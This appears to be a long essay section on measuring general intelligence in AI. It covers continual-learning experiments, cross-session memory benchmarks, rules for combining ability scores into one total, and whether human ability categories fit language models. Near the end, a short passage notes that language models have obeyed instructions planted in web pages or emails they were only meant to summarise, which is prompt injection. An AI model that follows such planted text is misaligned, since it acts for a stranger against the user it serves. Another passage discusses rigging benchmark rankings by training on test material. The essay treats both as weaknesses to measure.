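The experiment used a small model and tested facts rather than skills, and the developers had to build in the memory layer before training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) removes the last restriction by adding memory layers to existing models. It reports that these models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas models given ordinary training learned little and did much worse on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark.

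The AGI Score also uses GSM8K to award arithmetic points, so a system could gain points for memory while losing points elsewhere. A grader who tests mathematics first and memory a week later would miss the loss. If a system learns by changing its weights, the grader should repeat the tests for the other nine domains after the week of experience.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, used invented facts, so that the model could not have met them before. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. In the main experiment they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on a series of twenty facts, one at a time, merging a new LoRA adapter into the weights after each. They then asked questions that did not state the fact. Some only required recall, but others required using it, such as whether a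 Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (The cold would melt it.)

The choice of training examples made a large difference. When they repeated the same statement of each fact in two formats, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after learning the twentieth. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. Stating a fact in the prompt was still far more reliable than training the model on it. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly that way, though under more lenient marking.

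O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the model forgot the original fact because it had learned it poorly. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the training separately for the original and the later ones. With repeated statements for the later facts, the model answered 8–9% of questions about the original fact correctly, regardless of how it had learned that fact. With varied examples for the later facts, it answered 44–48% correctly. The forgetting was therefore mostly caused by the later training. Forcing each new adapter to act on a different part of the weights from the earlier ones barely helped, raising accuracy on the harder questions from 44.4% to 46.7%.

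In 54 cases after repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about a fact. In the median one of these cases, it still retained 69% of the increase in the statement's log-probability (a measure of the probability the model assigns to the sentence) that training had produced. In human terms, this looks partly like a retrieval failure, which the AGI Score counts as a separate domain from storage. A grader who saw only the wrong answers would attribute the whole failure to storage.

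Some researchers avoid overwriting by adding new parts and leaving the old ones unchanged. *WeAct* (2026) describes an agent that switches between adapters in a library. Its developers added an adapter for writing code while keeping the base model and existing adapters fixed. Accuracy rose on two sets of science problems, and results on two other tests did not get worse. This approach suits skills that developers can train separately on prepared data. Everyday experience is not sorted and prepared in this way, and a separate adapter for every fact about a user would soon become unmanageable.

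### Test-time training and learned memory tables

With test-time training, a model keeps learning while in use. As it reads a document, it can predict each next word, measure its error, and adjust some of its weights or a small memory to reduce the error before reading on. The document itself supplies the correct answers. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that this contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps useful adjustments for later interactions. If the software discards them at the end of a session, the model returns to its earlier state, but keeping them for months makes catastrophic forgetting a problem again.

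*Delta N-gram* (2026) lets a language model learn during use while protecting its old knowledge. The model already looked up short runs of text in a large table, and the developers trained a small network to turn each new piece of text into changes to that table. The system stores the changes in a separate patch, so the original table stays intact and the developers can recover what the model knew before. Writing to the patch is meant to take about as much computation as reading the text.

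The writer comes in two versions. The plain version reads new text using only the original table, so it can't use anything the system has stored since. The other also uses the patch, so it can connect a new report to a person it stored earlier. However, it has to process everything in order, and a mistake in the patch can influence what it writes later. Human memory has a similar weakness, since a false belief can affect how people remember later events.

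### Learning outside the weights

Most agents today learn by keeping notes, examples or procedures outside the model. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes their memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading. For example, an agent that fails to book a room because the form needs a department code can write down the rule, check it against its other notes, and read it the next time. The model's weights do not change, so there is no catastrophic forgetting. But the agent can store a false rule, miss a contradiction between notes, or fail to find a note when it needs it.

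*Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much such memory helps by comparing agents with and without it. The agents used Mistral Large with frozen weights and had four tries at each of 97 tasks that depended on knowledge the model lacked. Agents without memory succeeded in 6.4% of tries, compared with about 10% for agents that learned from experience and 17% for those that learned from instruction. The gains were statistically significant.

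The advantage disappeared when the measure was success on all four tries at a task, as one would expect if an agent has to fail once before it learns the rule. A test that measures only reliability from the start would therefore miss this kind of learning, which shows up only as improvement from one try to the next.

### Benchmarks of memory across sessions

Older memory benchmarks mostly consist of questions about past conversations. LoCoMo covers long dialogues, and LongMemEval also tests whether a system notices that a fact has changed and declines to answer when the record is insufficient. The questions resemble Hendrycks and colleagues' items on the user's weight and past events. According to *MemoryArena* (2026), current memory systems score almost perfectly on such benchmarks, but it is unclear whether this helps agents work better. *MemoryArena* therefore links tasks across sessions,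 in areas such as web navigation and planning, so that an agent can complete a later task only if it has kept track of information from earlier ones.

*Continual Learning Exam* applies the idea to professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. Later levels depend on facts, files and methods from earlier ones. In one task, an engineer's company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes that the company has missed, uses the list to investigate a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers.

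The developers tested 17 combinations of models and harnesses, all with frozen weights. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42% of the 600 levels with one attempt each, and 48% when it could try again after feedback. With the second attempt, it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the 17 combinations, the median share of tasks passed fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth.

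Much of the fall could come from the scoring rather than from poor memory. A failure ends the task, so every later level counts as failed too. To pass a level, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, and the average checklist has about 27 items. An agent that got each item right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a 27-item level only 58% of the time (0.98²⁷ ≈ 0.58), even with a perfect memory.

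Another AI model grades the work, and its grades matched those of human graders on 96.9% of checklist items in a sample. If its errors were independent, its grades would differ from theirs on at least one item in more than half of the levels. Its errors probably cluster, and many would occur in levels the agent failed anyway, but a single wrong grade can still end a task early.

The harness again made a large difference. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses that retain experience in different ways. When allowed a second attempt, the models passed an average of 28% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. The harnesses differ in more than memory, so the 11-point gap does not measure the effect of memory alone.

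An evaluator could isolate the contribution of memory by running the same agents again and clearing all of the harness's stored information before each new task. The benchmark's developers describe this comparison but did not run it. It would measure only what carries over from one task to another, because files and records from earlier levels of a task stay available in the simulated applications, where an agent can look up its earlier work without remembering it.

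## Combining ability scores into one number

GPT-5 reached an AGI Score of 57% despite scoring zero on long-term memory storage. Whether 57% is a fair summary depends on the rule for combining the ten domain scores. Other rules researchers have proposed give totals between 0% and 64% from the same scores.

### What the equal-weight sum assumes

The AGI Score is the average of the ten domain scores, so a point counts the same in every domain. A system that lost four points in mathematics and gained four in speed would keep the same AGI Score. Decision theorists call such a rule compensatory because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Under a non-compensatory rule, strengths elsewhere cannot offset a serious weakness.

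Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the separate domain scores (the cognitive profile) as well as the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'".

"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine, with overall intelligence as its horsepower, and says that a mind is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". The analogy is an argument against adding up points. If a car's fuel pump fails, better pistons don't help, and rating the engine at 90% because nine of its ten parts work would be misleading. Taken literally, the analogy would give GPT-5 a total near zero, because its weakest ability would limit its score.

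Human amnesia fits neither a sum of ability scores, where strengths make up for weaknesses, nor a model where one failed ability disables the rest. Henry Molaison, an American patient, lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored above average on an intelligence test, so the surgery had not disabled his other abilities. But his reasoning did not make up for his memory loss, and he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life.

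Brett Reynolds, in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, distinguishes two assumptions behind any sum of ability scores. The first is that gains in one ability may offset failures in another. He considers this acceptable for a descriptive index, but not where a single failure rules out the intended use. The second is that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere, which putting all the scores on a common scale does not ensure. In the AGI Score, calculus earns 2 points and following a rhythm earns 1, but nobody has shown that calculus represents twice as much ability.

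Weighting the domains equally doesn't give them equal influence on comparisons between systems. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and seven of those points came from On-the-Spot Reasoning but only one from General Knowledge. A domain where all systems score about the same hardly affects their ranking, whatever its weight.

The combining rule seldom matters much for people. Standard IQ totals are also compensatory, since testers add up the subtest scores, but people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others, so few have full marks in some abilities and nothing in others.

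The rule can also matter little for ranking AI models. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long inputs, combined three category scores for 26 models in several ways. Switching from its usual rule, the harmonic mean, to an ordinary average or a geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. The size of the scores changed more. A model with 90, 90 and 30 averages 70, but its harmonic mean is 54. (ATLAS prints 50.6, which seems to be a slip.)

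### From the average to the minimum

These rules all belong to one family, the generalized mean. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, written as fractions from 0 to 1, then

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is 10 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the ten scores. As p goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

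The formula does not work at p = 0, because 1/p would mean dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. For small p, s^p is roughly 1 + p × log s, so the average of these terms is about 1 + p × (the average log). Raising that to the power 1/p gives about e to the average log, which is the geometric mean.

The table applies the formula to an invented system with two abilities, scored at 90% and 10%, and to the published domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

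| p | Rule | 90% and 10% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 50% | 27% | 57% |
| 0.5 | Between average and geometric mean | 40% | 15% | 49% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| −∞ | Minimum | 10% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-5 at p = 0.5, the square roots of the ten scores add up to 7.005, and (7.005 ÷ 10)² ≈ 0.49. Its zero for long-term memory storage lowers the result, but the other nine domains still count. When p is 0 or below, a single zero makes the whole result zero.

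*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for long AI-generated videos, shows why someone might prefer the geometric mean. It rates a video on whether it follows the instructions, stays consistent and looks plausible. A video that scores 0.6 on all three has the same average as one that scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335. Few viewers would call the two videos equally good if the second was almost entirely implausible.

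### How much depends on the zero

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because of a single domain. The geometric mean of the other nine is 58%. Developers of indexes often avoid this collapse by setting a floor, a tiny number that replaces any zero. The choice of floor then largely decides the result:

| Value used for GPT-5's storage score | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% |
| 0.000000001 | 57% | 8% |
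| 0.000001 | 57% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 49% |

Published indices treat zero scores differently. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes an index of progress towards AGI, lets a zero on any axis make the total zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, sets a floor of 10⁻⁹ and describes its effect on other scores as negligible. But for an organisation with a zero in one of ten domains, making the floor a thousand times smaller halves the total.

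The memory test doesn't determine which value to use. Its smallest items are worth 1 point, so the lowest possible score above zero is 0.1. If GPT-5 had reproduced one limerick a day later, its AGI Score would have risen from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

GPT-5's zero also depends on the graders' decision not to count saved notes. If they had given it the maximum of 6 points for text notes, its AGI Score would have risen by 6 points and its geometric mean from 0 to 58.

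The geometric mean also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. Fourati applies it within domains, with a floor of 10⁻⁶. GPT-5's score for On-the-Spot Reasoning falls from 70% to 5%, or to 19% with abilities weighted by points, mainly because GPT-5 missed the single point for adaptation. GPT-4's General Knowledge score falls from 80% to 6% because it had no points for culture. Fourati concludes that the published domain scores are inflated. These drops show at least as clearly that long lists of abilities produce zeros. If psychologists scored people on all 80 or more narrow CHC abilities and treated a failed test as a zero, many capable people would also have a geometric mean near zero.

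### Fourati's coherence-based measure

Fourati thinks that general intelligence requires competence across all the essential abilities, so an average flatters an uneven system. But he also finds strict rules too harsh, because they reduce real progress to almost nothing. He therefore avoids picking one value of p and averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

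The coherence score is the area under the curve of M_p plotted against p, divided by the curve's width. A system that scores 60% in every domain has a flat line and a coherence score of 60%. If the domain scores are uneven, the curve drops towards the left and the coherence score is lower than their average.

Fourati gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, against averages of 27% and 58%. He used the first version of GPT-5's scores. With the corrected scores, which average 57%, the formula gives about 23%. He also sets the floor at 10⁻⁶. He defines the scores as running from 0 to 100, but the 16% he reports for GPT-5's geometric mean matches scores written as fractions. On the 0–100 scale, the same floor would give a geometric mean of about 10%.

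Nearly all of GPT-5's 24% comes from the right-hand half of the curve. Its M_p is less than 1% for p below −0.25. A system with a zero in any domain therefore gets no credit over almost half of the range of p, however well it does in the other domains. The system Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, with full marks in nine domains and no memory, would have a coherence score of about 38%.

Fourati's coherence score jumps when a zero disappears. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that raises storage from zero to 30% but is otherwise unchanged. Its average would rise by three points, from 58% to 61%. By his formula, its coherence score would rise by 31 points, from 24% to about 55%, compared with a rise of 17 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This may seem reasonable to someone who thinks amnesia is GPT-5's main flaw, but it also means that the score for current systems depends mostly on whether any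 ability scores zero.

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with results on hard reasoning benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its coherence score of 7%. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, each on a different benchmark. Percentages on different tests also need not mean the same thing. Ordinary people average 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so a measure of generality that matched that benchmark would put the average person at 60% of general intelligence.

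Fourati's other example has no zeros, so the coherence score is much closer to the average. He takes four models' scores on 17 benchmarks from a Google DeepMind report and calculates a coherence score of 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose average is 72%.

The choice of average can still change which model ranks higher. On the same 17 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averages 58% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 57%, but their geometric means are 40% and 42%. Most of the reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. The geometric mean ranking is useful for choosing a model to operate a computer, but misleading for someone who wants help with chemistry.

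### Weights taken from human data

Another response is to keep the sum but change the weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds objects that equal weights treat a system with no memory as equivalent to one that is merely slow. He proposes

weight = λ × (share of *g*-loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of structural importance)

An ability's *g*-loading is how strongly it is linked to *g*. Its structural importance is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it. Reynolds suggests varying λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and reporting the resulting range of scores next to the equal-weight score.

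His example weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% for working memory, 12% for reading and writing combined, 8% each for sight and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed. With these weights, GPT-4 scores about 30% and GPT-5 about 64%, both higher than under equal weights.

The example weights slightly worsen the original problem, since a system that is perfect except for having no long-term memory would score 93% instead of 90%. This happens because *g*-loadings come from differences between people, and nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test has a working long-term memory.

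Weights based on human data may also be wrong for machines. People's abilities correlate partly because of shared biology and schooling. A language model's knowledge, literacy and mathematics could correlate because it learns them all from the same training text. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and no long-term memory, a combination that rarely occurs in the human samples used to derive the weights.

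The pattern of variation in AI models' scores may change too quickly to supply better weights. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer (2026) of model scores on four benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in 2023–2024, but only 64% after models that reason before answering had arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four benchmarks are very few.

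Reynolds accepts that human correlations are only a starting point. He proposes that AI developers weaken one ability at a time and measure how much the others decline, or strengthen it and see whether the system becomes more reliable. They could then choose the ability weights that best predict success in use. Such experiments would be unethical in people, and outsiders can't easily run them on a closed commercial model. Developers would also have to add long-term memory to a system that lacks it before they could learn much by degrading it.

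### The homeostatic-cluster account

The weights are part of a broader theory in which Reynolds regards general intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster." Philosophers of science use this term for a set of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a biological species, the standard example, share many traits because of common ancestry and reproduction, though no single trait is essential. Reynolds's cluster consists of abilities and the mechanisms that preserve them under stress, so a good score on one afternoon would show the abilities but not the mechanisms.

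He therefore proposes three indices, each from 0 to 1, that require repeated testing:

- Profile stability compares the ten domain scores before and after a disturbance, such as a delay, a change in wording or the loss of a tool. With r as the average correlation between the two sets, the index is (1 + r) ÷ 2.
- Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days.
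- Error decay measures how far the system reduces its mistakes over about five attempts with feedback, with a deduction if it slips back along the way.

If every score fell by half, the profile stability index would still be 1, because the correlation would still be perfect. Reynolds therefore asks evaluators to report the drop in the overall level alongside the index.

Reynolds combines the three indices into a stability index with a geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67, but their geometric mean is about 0.55. GPT-5 keeps nothing between sessions, so its durable learning is zero. Reynolds replaces that zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶, so GPT-5's stability could not exceed 0.01 even if the other two indices were perfect. This missing memory takes seven points off the weighted total but leaves the stability index near zero, so the two numbers give very different impressions of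 GPT-5.

Reynolds illustrates the indices with invented data. He predicts that two systems with similar totals but stability scores at least 0.2 apart will perform differently in practical use within six months. If they perform equally well, he writes, the stability index adds nothing.

### Pass marks on every ability

An evaluator can also require a minimum score in every ability instead of calculating a total. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a profile of ten faculties without combining them, but they write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Anyone who used this to decide whether a system was AGI would be requiring a minimum in every faculty.

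Setting a minimum mark for each faculty avoids some of the earlier difficulties. The evaluator doesn't need weights or a floor, and doesn't have to assume that a point of memory equals a point of mathematics. But the marks have to be much lower than the average the evaluator wants, because few people are above the median on all ten faculties. With the marks at the 5th percentile, about 78% of people would pass if each pair of faculties correlated at 0.6. The lower marks would be a better test for the absence of serious weaknesses, because they would not fail most of the people who define the standard.

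Measurement errors add up when a system has to pass ten tests. If its ability is slightly above the pass mark on each test and it has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it will pass all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Reynolds suggests a mixture, with requirements for both the weighted total and stability. His lowest tier requires a total above 60% and stability above 0.75. The middle tier requires 75% and 0.85, with durable learning above 0.7 after three days. The top tier requires 90% and 0.9, with all three indices above levels calibrated on people. He describes these numbers as templates. GPT-5's total of 64% is high enough for the lowest tier, but its stability is too low.

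Reynolds wants regulators to use the tiers to trigger oversight, from regular assessments up to restrictions on deployment. A strict rule seems wrong for this. Under one, a system with a weighted total of 93% and no memory between sessions would not reach any tier, though it might do serious damage within a single session. An unnecessary safety review does much less harm than a missed one, so regulators should prefer a rule that triggers too early to one that triggers too late. Strict marks make more sense for announcing that AGI has arrived, because a premature claim would be more misleading than a late one.

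The rule for combining scores makes no difference if the standard is 100%, as it is for Hendrycks and colleagues, because every version of the generalized mean reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. The rule matters when the standard is lower. For example, a system could reach the 95% in Khoja's forecast while scoring little more than 50% in one domain.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the list of CHC abilities comes from a source that AGI researchers cannot revise, but the weights and the combining rule are discretionary. A company could therefore choose the rule after seeing its results. Before testing, anyone who plans to declare that a system has reached AGI should announce the rule, the floor for zeros and the treatment of memory features.

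### Tracking progress with a total

An average is better than the minimum for tracking systems over time because it rises with any improvement. The minimum is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it would show no progress between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no set of weights or value of p can put GPT-4 ahead, although the size of the gap depends on both.

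Later systems may be harder to rank, since one could be better at memory and worse at hearing. This problem arose in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which evaluates how models affect their users. Leaving out either of two component benchmarks reversed the order of two models, Terra and Luna, on the positive criteria. Terra kept its lead on the negative criteria whichever benchmark was left out. ImpactBench recommends publishing such sensitivity analyses next to the totals.

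A simple check of this kind is to recompute GPT-5's average with one domain left out at a time. The average falls to 52% without either mathematics or reading and writing, and rises to 63% without storage. A newspaper that reported "57%, or between 52% and 63% depending on which domain is left out" would give readers a fairer idea of how robust the number is.

A total score also influences what developers work on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how a developer could raise a model's rank by training it on the test material. If the ranking uses an average, the best strategy is to train on the datasets with the largest possible gains until the model is ahead. A company that wanted ten more points on the AGI Score could similarly look for the ten that are easiest to gain, perhaps seven from Speed and three from hearing, without improving memory.

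Under a geometric mean, the gain from a small improvement in a domain is inversely proportional to the domain's current score. If GPT-5 had one point for storage, raising its Speed score from 3 to 4 would increase its geometric mean by 1.4 percentage points, while raising its General Knowledge score from 9 to 10 would increase it by 0.5. A developer judged this way has more reason to work on weaknesses, but also more reason to aim for just one point in any domain where its model has none.

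### Reporting only the profile

The separate scores are more useful than any total for finding weaknesses. A system with 57% in every domain would have the same AGI Score as GPT-5, but its engineers would have different weaknesses to fix. Burnell and colleagues want profiles of separate scores for this purpose. Profiles also let readers apply their own weights. A call centre can give more weight to speech and conversation, and someone who needs a research assistant can give more weight to reasoning and memory.

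Combining scores loses information that cannot be recovered from the total. In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Reynolds describes a 100-item test on which a model's scores rise by 0.2 on 50 items and fall by 0.2 on the other 50. The average does not change, although the model now behaves differently on every item. He cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, while the scores on individual items moved by almost seven.

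A domain profile can also hide gains and losses that cancel out within a domain. For example, if a later version of GPT-5 gained the point for rhythm and lost one for its voice, its profile would look the same. Reynolds therefore asks developers to keep item-level results and, where they can't publish them, to let independent auditors see them.

Profiles are harder to use than a single score when making one decision, such as which of two models to buy or whether a law applies. Readers given ten scores and no total will often combine them anyway, by counting how many are above the human median or by looking at the lowest one. These methods are no more neutral than a published formula, which other people can at least check.

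## Whether human ability categories describe machine cognition

Psychologists developed categories such as fluid reasoning and working memory by testing people. When Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 7 out of 10 for On-the-Spot Reasoning, they assume that the category also fits a language model. Critics make four arguments against this assumption, and an argument that undermines one use of a score may not affect another.

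### What differences between people can show about one mind

The correlations behind CHC theory describe a population. They describe each person's mind only if the same structure holds within every individual, which researchers have rarely checked. Fluid reasoning could therefore be a good way to sort people without being a component of anyone's mind, in which case there would be little reason to look for it as a component of a language model.

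Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, explain the gap with an imaginary test-taker called John. Suppose a statistical model gives people at John's level of intelligence a 0.70 probability of solving 2 + 2. This could mean that John would get it right seven times in ten, or that 70% of people at his level always get it right and 30% always get it wrong. One round of testing would produce the same data either way.

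Researchers could tell the two apart only by asking John the same question many times and erasing his memory after each attempt. Since they can't, Borsboom and colleagues call the step from populations to individuals "little more than an article of faith". They argue that a factor model of how people differ doesn't support the claim that Einstein needed extraordinary intelligence to come up with E = mc².

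An evaluator can't ask John the same question a hundred times without him remembering earlier attempts, but can do this with a language model by starting a new session each time. This would show whether the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly or always answers the same 70% of questions correctly. It would not show whether human ability categories fit the model.

The pattern within a person can even be the reverse of the pattern across people. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a given typist tends to make more when typing faster. The condition under which the two patterns agree is called ergodicity. It requires everyone to have the same structure, and averages and correlations to stay the same over time. The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that psychological data seldom meet these requirements.

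*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) compared the correlations between cognitive tasks within each person with the usual correlations across people. In the study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did nine tasks on about 100 days over six months, which gave enough data to calculate a separate set of correlations for each person. The tasks covered perceptual speed, working memory and episodic memory (memory for recent events), each with words, numbers and shapes.

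The structures within individuals varied from person to person and were very different from the structure across people. Working memory accounted for the largest share of the common variation at both levels, but *g* was much weaker within individuals. Schmiedek and colleagues think this is to be expected because different causes operate at the two levels. For example, genes differ between people but not from day to day, while the weather changes from day to day but is the same for everyone in a town.

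Two-thirds of the participants were university students, so the results may not hold for everyone. Daily changes in scores also don't directly show the mind's components, since a bad night's sleep can lower every score at once. But the study is good evidence that researchers can't infer the structure of one mind from the structure of a population.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, responds to an objection by the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. In 2003 Borsboom and his co-authors had allowed that differences in ability may cause differences in scores between people, but denied that ability plays any causal role within an individual. Weinberger thinks a cause has to work within individuals. On this view, if Jane outscores John because she has greater ability, John would score higher if his own ability rose. Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the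 strong assumptions involved in treating a factor as a cause. Correlations alone do not justify those assumptions.

The between-person argument applies little to Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, because they describe what a system can do and make no claims about its components. It applies more to Hendrycks and colleagues, who write that current systems have deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery". They are right about long-term memory, but engineers know this from how developers run the models, not from factor analysis. Nobody has comparable evidence that GPT-5 has a reasoning component that works at 70% of human strength.

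### Abilities that the categories leave out

Factor analysis misses abilities that nearly all adults have, and a small calculation shows how completely. Suppose 99.9% of adults pass one test and 50% pass another. Even if everyone who fails the easy test also fails the hard one, the correlation between them is only

√((0.001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.999 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.03

An ability whose test scores correlate this weakly with other scores will not contribute to any factor. This does no harm when psychologists test people, because they can assume people have the ability, but a machine may lack it.

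Knowing whose instructions to follow is an ability of this kind. A secretary who opens a letter telling her to send her employer's files to a stranger would not do it, so intelligence tests don't need to measure this ability. Language models have sometimes obeyed instructions in a web page or an email that they were only supposed to summarise, a weakness security researchers call prompt injection. CHC theory has no category for this ability, and none of the narrow abilities in the AGI Score covers it.

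The argument applies only to abilities in which people hardly vary, because CHC theory leaves out only those. Almost everyone can form long-term memories, but some people do it better than others, so CHC theory includes learning efficiency, the category in which GPT-5 had its largest gap.

Evaluators can also fill gaps by hand, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for invented facts and Burnell and colleagues did with evidence from patients with brain damage. Both methods work only if somebody has already seen the ability fail, in a patient or in a machine. Invented facts were easy to include because language models were notorious for them by 2025, but both methods will miss failures that are unique to machines and that nobody has noticed yet.

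Machines may also have strengths that no human category covers. Burnell and colleagues think artificial systems will likely have cognitive processes that humans lack, and that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to machines. The AGI Score gives no credit for strengths outside the human categories, and little for human abilities that a machine has to an unusual degree. For example, its example questions are specific to English, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that writes well in a hundred languages earns the same points for writing as one that knows only English.

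Leaving out a system's extra strengths is reasonable if the question is whether it matches a well-educated adult, because those strengths don't affect the answer. The omission is more serious when someone wants to know what the system might do. A profile with ten familiar headings can look like a complete description of a machine even when it omits the machine's most unusual abilities.

### Equal scores from different processes

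Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists have collected evidence of it for many decades, but only for tests taken by people. A machine might get the same score in a different way, and the score would then measure something else.

In the Woodcock–Johnson test Numbers Reversed, a person hears 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 6 and has to hold the digits in mind while reversing them. A language model receives the digits as text, which stays in its context window while it answers, so the task is closer to copying a list from a page, starting at the bottom. If the model makes a mistake, it may be because the software grouped several digits into one token. If a person and a model both manage eight digits, only the person's score is evidence of how much the test-taker can hold in mind. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory for text.

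Legg and Hutter (2006) note in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that some intelligence tests include memory and calculation tasks, which people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence but which are trivial for computers.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. If it holds, two test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model,

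expected score = a + b × ability

where ability is 0 for an average person, a is that person's score, and b is the rise in score for each unit of ability. The values of a and b must be the same for people and machines. Suppose that a is 50 and b is 10 for people, but that the format makes the test easier for language models, so that a is 70 for them. A person who scores 70 is two units above average, while a model with the same score has only average ability. If b is also lower for models, say 5, a gain of ten points means two units of extra ability for a model and one for a person.

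Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers compare several tests of it. On Raven's matrices, for example, models do better with text descriptions than with images. If people do not show the same gap, at least one of the formats does not measure reasoning in the same way in people and machines. But if every reasoning test were easier for machines by the same amount, the results would look just like greater reasoning ability.

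Invariance can fail even within one group of people. Schmiedek and colleagues compared their tasks with an established intelligence test before and after the months of practice. Before practice, their working memory tasks correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 with reasoning on that test (after correction for measurement error), depending on how fast the items appeared. After practice, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.68, and the drop was statistically significant at two of the three speeds. The perceptual speed tasks also became a worse measure of perceptual speed, as their correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.28.

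The participants had probably learned tricks that helped with these particular tasks. A language model trained on thousands of similar puzzles is more like the participants at the end of the study than at the beginning.

Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a machine's human-level results by the mechanisms that produce them in people. Their test case is Centaur, the model that other researchers trained on human choices from psychology experiments, and an experiment called the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant first picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own second choice, but sometimes leads to the other option's. The second pick may bring a reward. If a reward follows the less likely path, someone acting from habit tends to repeat their original pick, while someone who plans ahead switches to the other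 option, which is more likely to lead back to the rewarding choice. Psychologists use the pattern of choices to estimate how much each person plans.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task but no special training on it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the special training also matched human brain scans closely. Centaur's good fit is therefore weak evidence that it learned to think as people do. But the experiment does not show that Centaur works differently from people, since the comparison models were also language models and may share much of its processing.

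In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Reynolds reports a case in which human tests ranked machines wrongly. Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes. The results looked valid at first because scores that should correlate in theory did, such as those for sexism and racism (0.47). But ranking the models by their behavior in matched practical tasks gave a different order from the questionnaires, and for sexism and racism the order ran the opposite way.

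Attitude questionnaires are easier to distort than ability tests, because companies train models to give inoffensive answers and a model can sound fair-minded more easily than it can fake a correct proof. The study is still a warning for ability testing, because the usual checks on reliability and correlation did not detect that the ranking was wrong.

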